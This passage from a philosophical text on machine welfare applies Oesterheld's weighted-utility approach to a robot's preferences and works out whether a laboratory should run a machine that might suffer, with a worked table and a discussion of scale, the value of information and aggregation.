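Suppose the only candidates for the robot are a function that scores leaving the plate 1 and staying −1, and its exact opposite, and that the two are equally plausible in themselves. A chooser with the first aim would pick a robot built like this one with probability 0.09, and a chooser with the second aim would do so with probability 0.01, so the functions get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If someone holds the robot on the plate, its welfare is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8.

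Oesterheld's formula favours the ordinary reading because it assumes that the chooser is roughly rational. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, and Oesterheld accepts that the initial probabilities are ultimately subjective. The formula's sums are infinite and can depend on the order of their terms, and in practice nobody can compute them, even for a simulated automaton.

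He calls *U* an expected utility but warns that the name misleadingly suggests there is also an actual utility. In his view, the structure is all there is, and we only imagine that it has one true utility function. The 0.9 is therefore the weight given to the reading that the robot wants to leave, not the probability that this reading is true.

### Running a machine that may be in pain

We can weigh bridges in the same way. Suppose a laboratory can run a machine for an hour or leave it off. According to one bridge, the machine would suffer, with a value of −6. According to another, it would enjoy itself, with a value of 4. Leaving it off has a value of 0. If the pain bridge has weight *w*, the value of running the machine is

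−6*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 − 10*w*.

| Weight of the pain bridge | Value of running the machine | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | Run it |
| 0.4 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.5 | −1 | Leave it off |
| 0.9 | −5 | Leave it off |

The scale matters as much as the weights. Oesterheld notes that *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences, although 2*u* counts for twice as much when we add up different agents' welfare. Bridges have a similar problem, because we can't tell from the machine's behaviour whether its pain is worth −6 or −12. If it is worth −12, the laboratory should leave the machine off once *w* exceeds 0.25.

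Suppose first that one of the two bridges is correct and the laboratory doesn't know which. Then *w* is a probability. At *w* = 0.5, the hour will be worth either −6 or 4, and −1 is only the average. Without knowing which bridge is correct, the laboratory does best to leave the machine off and get 0. If it knew, it would run the machine only if the machine was happy, for an average value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, so finding out is worth up to 2 units. The machine's behaviour can't settle which bridge is correct, because both fit it, but a better theory of how valence relates to motivation might change *w*.

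If no fact makes either bridge correct, the arithmetic is the same, but *w* now measures how much each interpretation counts. There is no hidden answer that anyone could pay to learn. On Oesterheld's approach, the machine's welfare simply is −1.

The difference grows with the number of machines. If a thousand identical machines run for an hour and one universal bridge is correct, either all of them suffer or all enjoy themselves, so the total is either −6,000 or 4,000. Someone who especially wants to avoid disasters might refuse to run them even if *w* were only 0.1. If there is no fact about which bridge is correct, the total at *w* = 0.5 is −1,000, with no risk of anything worse.

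Averaging has an odd consequence when there is no fact to discover. At *w* = 0.4, the machine's welfare is exactly 0, the same as a stone's, although neither bridge implies that the machine is anything like a stone. Someone who finds this unacceptable can reject averaging and refuse to run any machine that suffers on at least one reasonable interpretation. This rule would also forbid machines that are happy on almost every interpretation, and anyone using it would have to decide which interpretations are reasonable.
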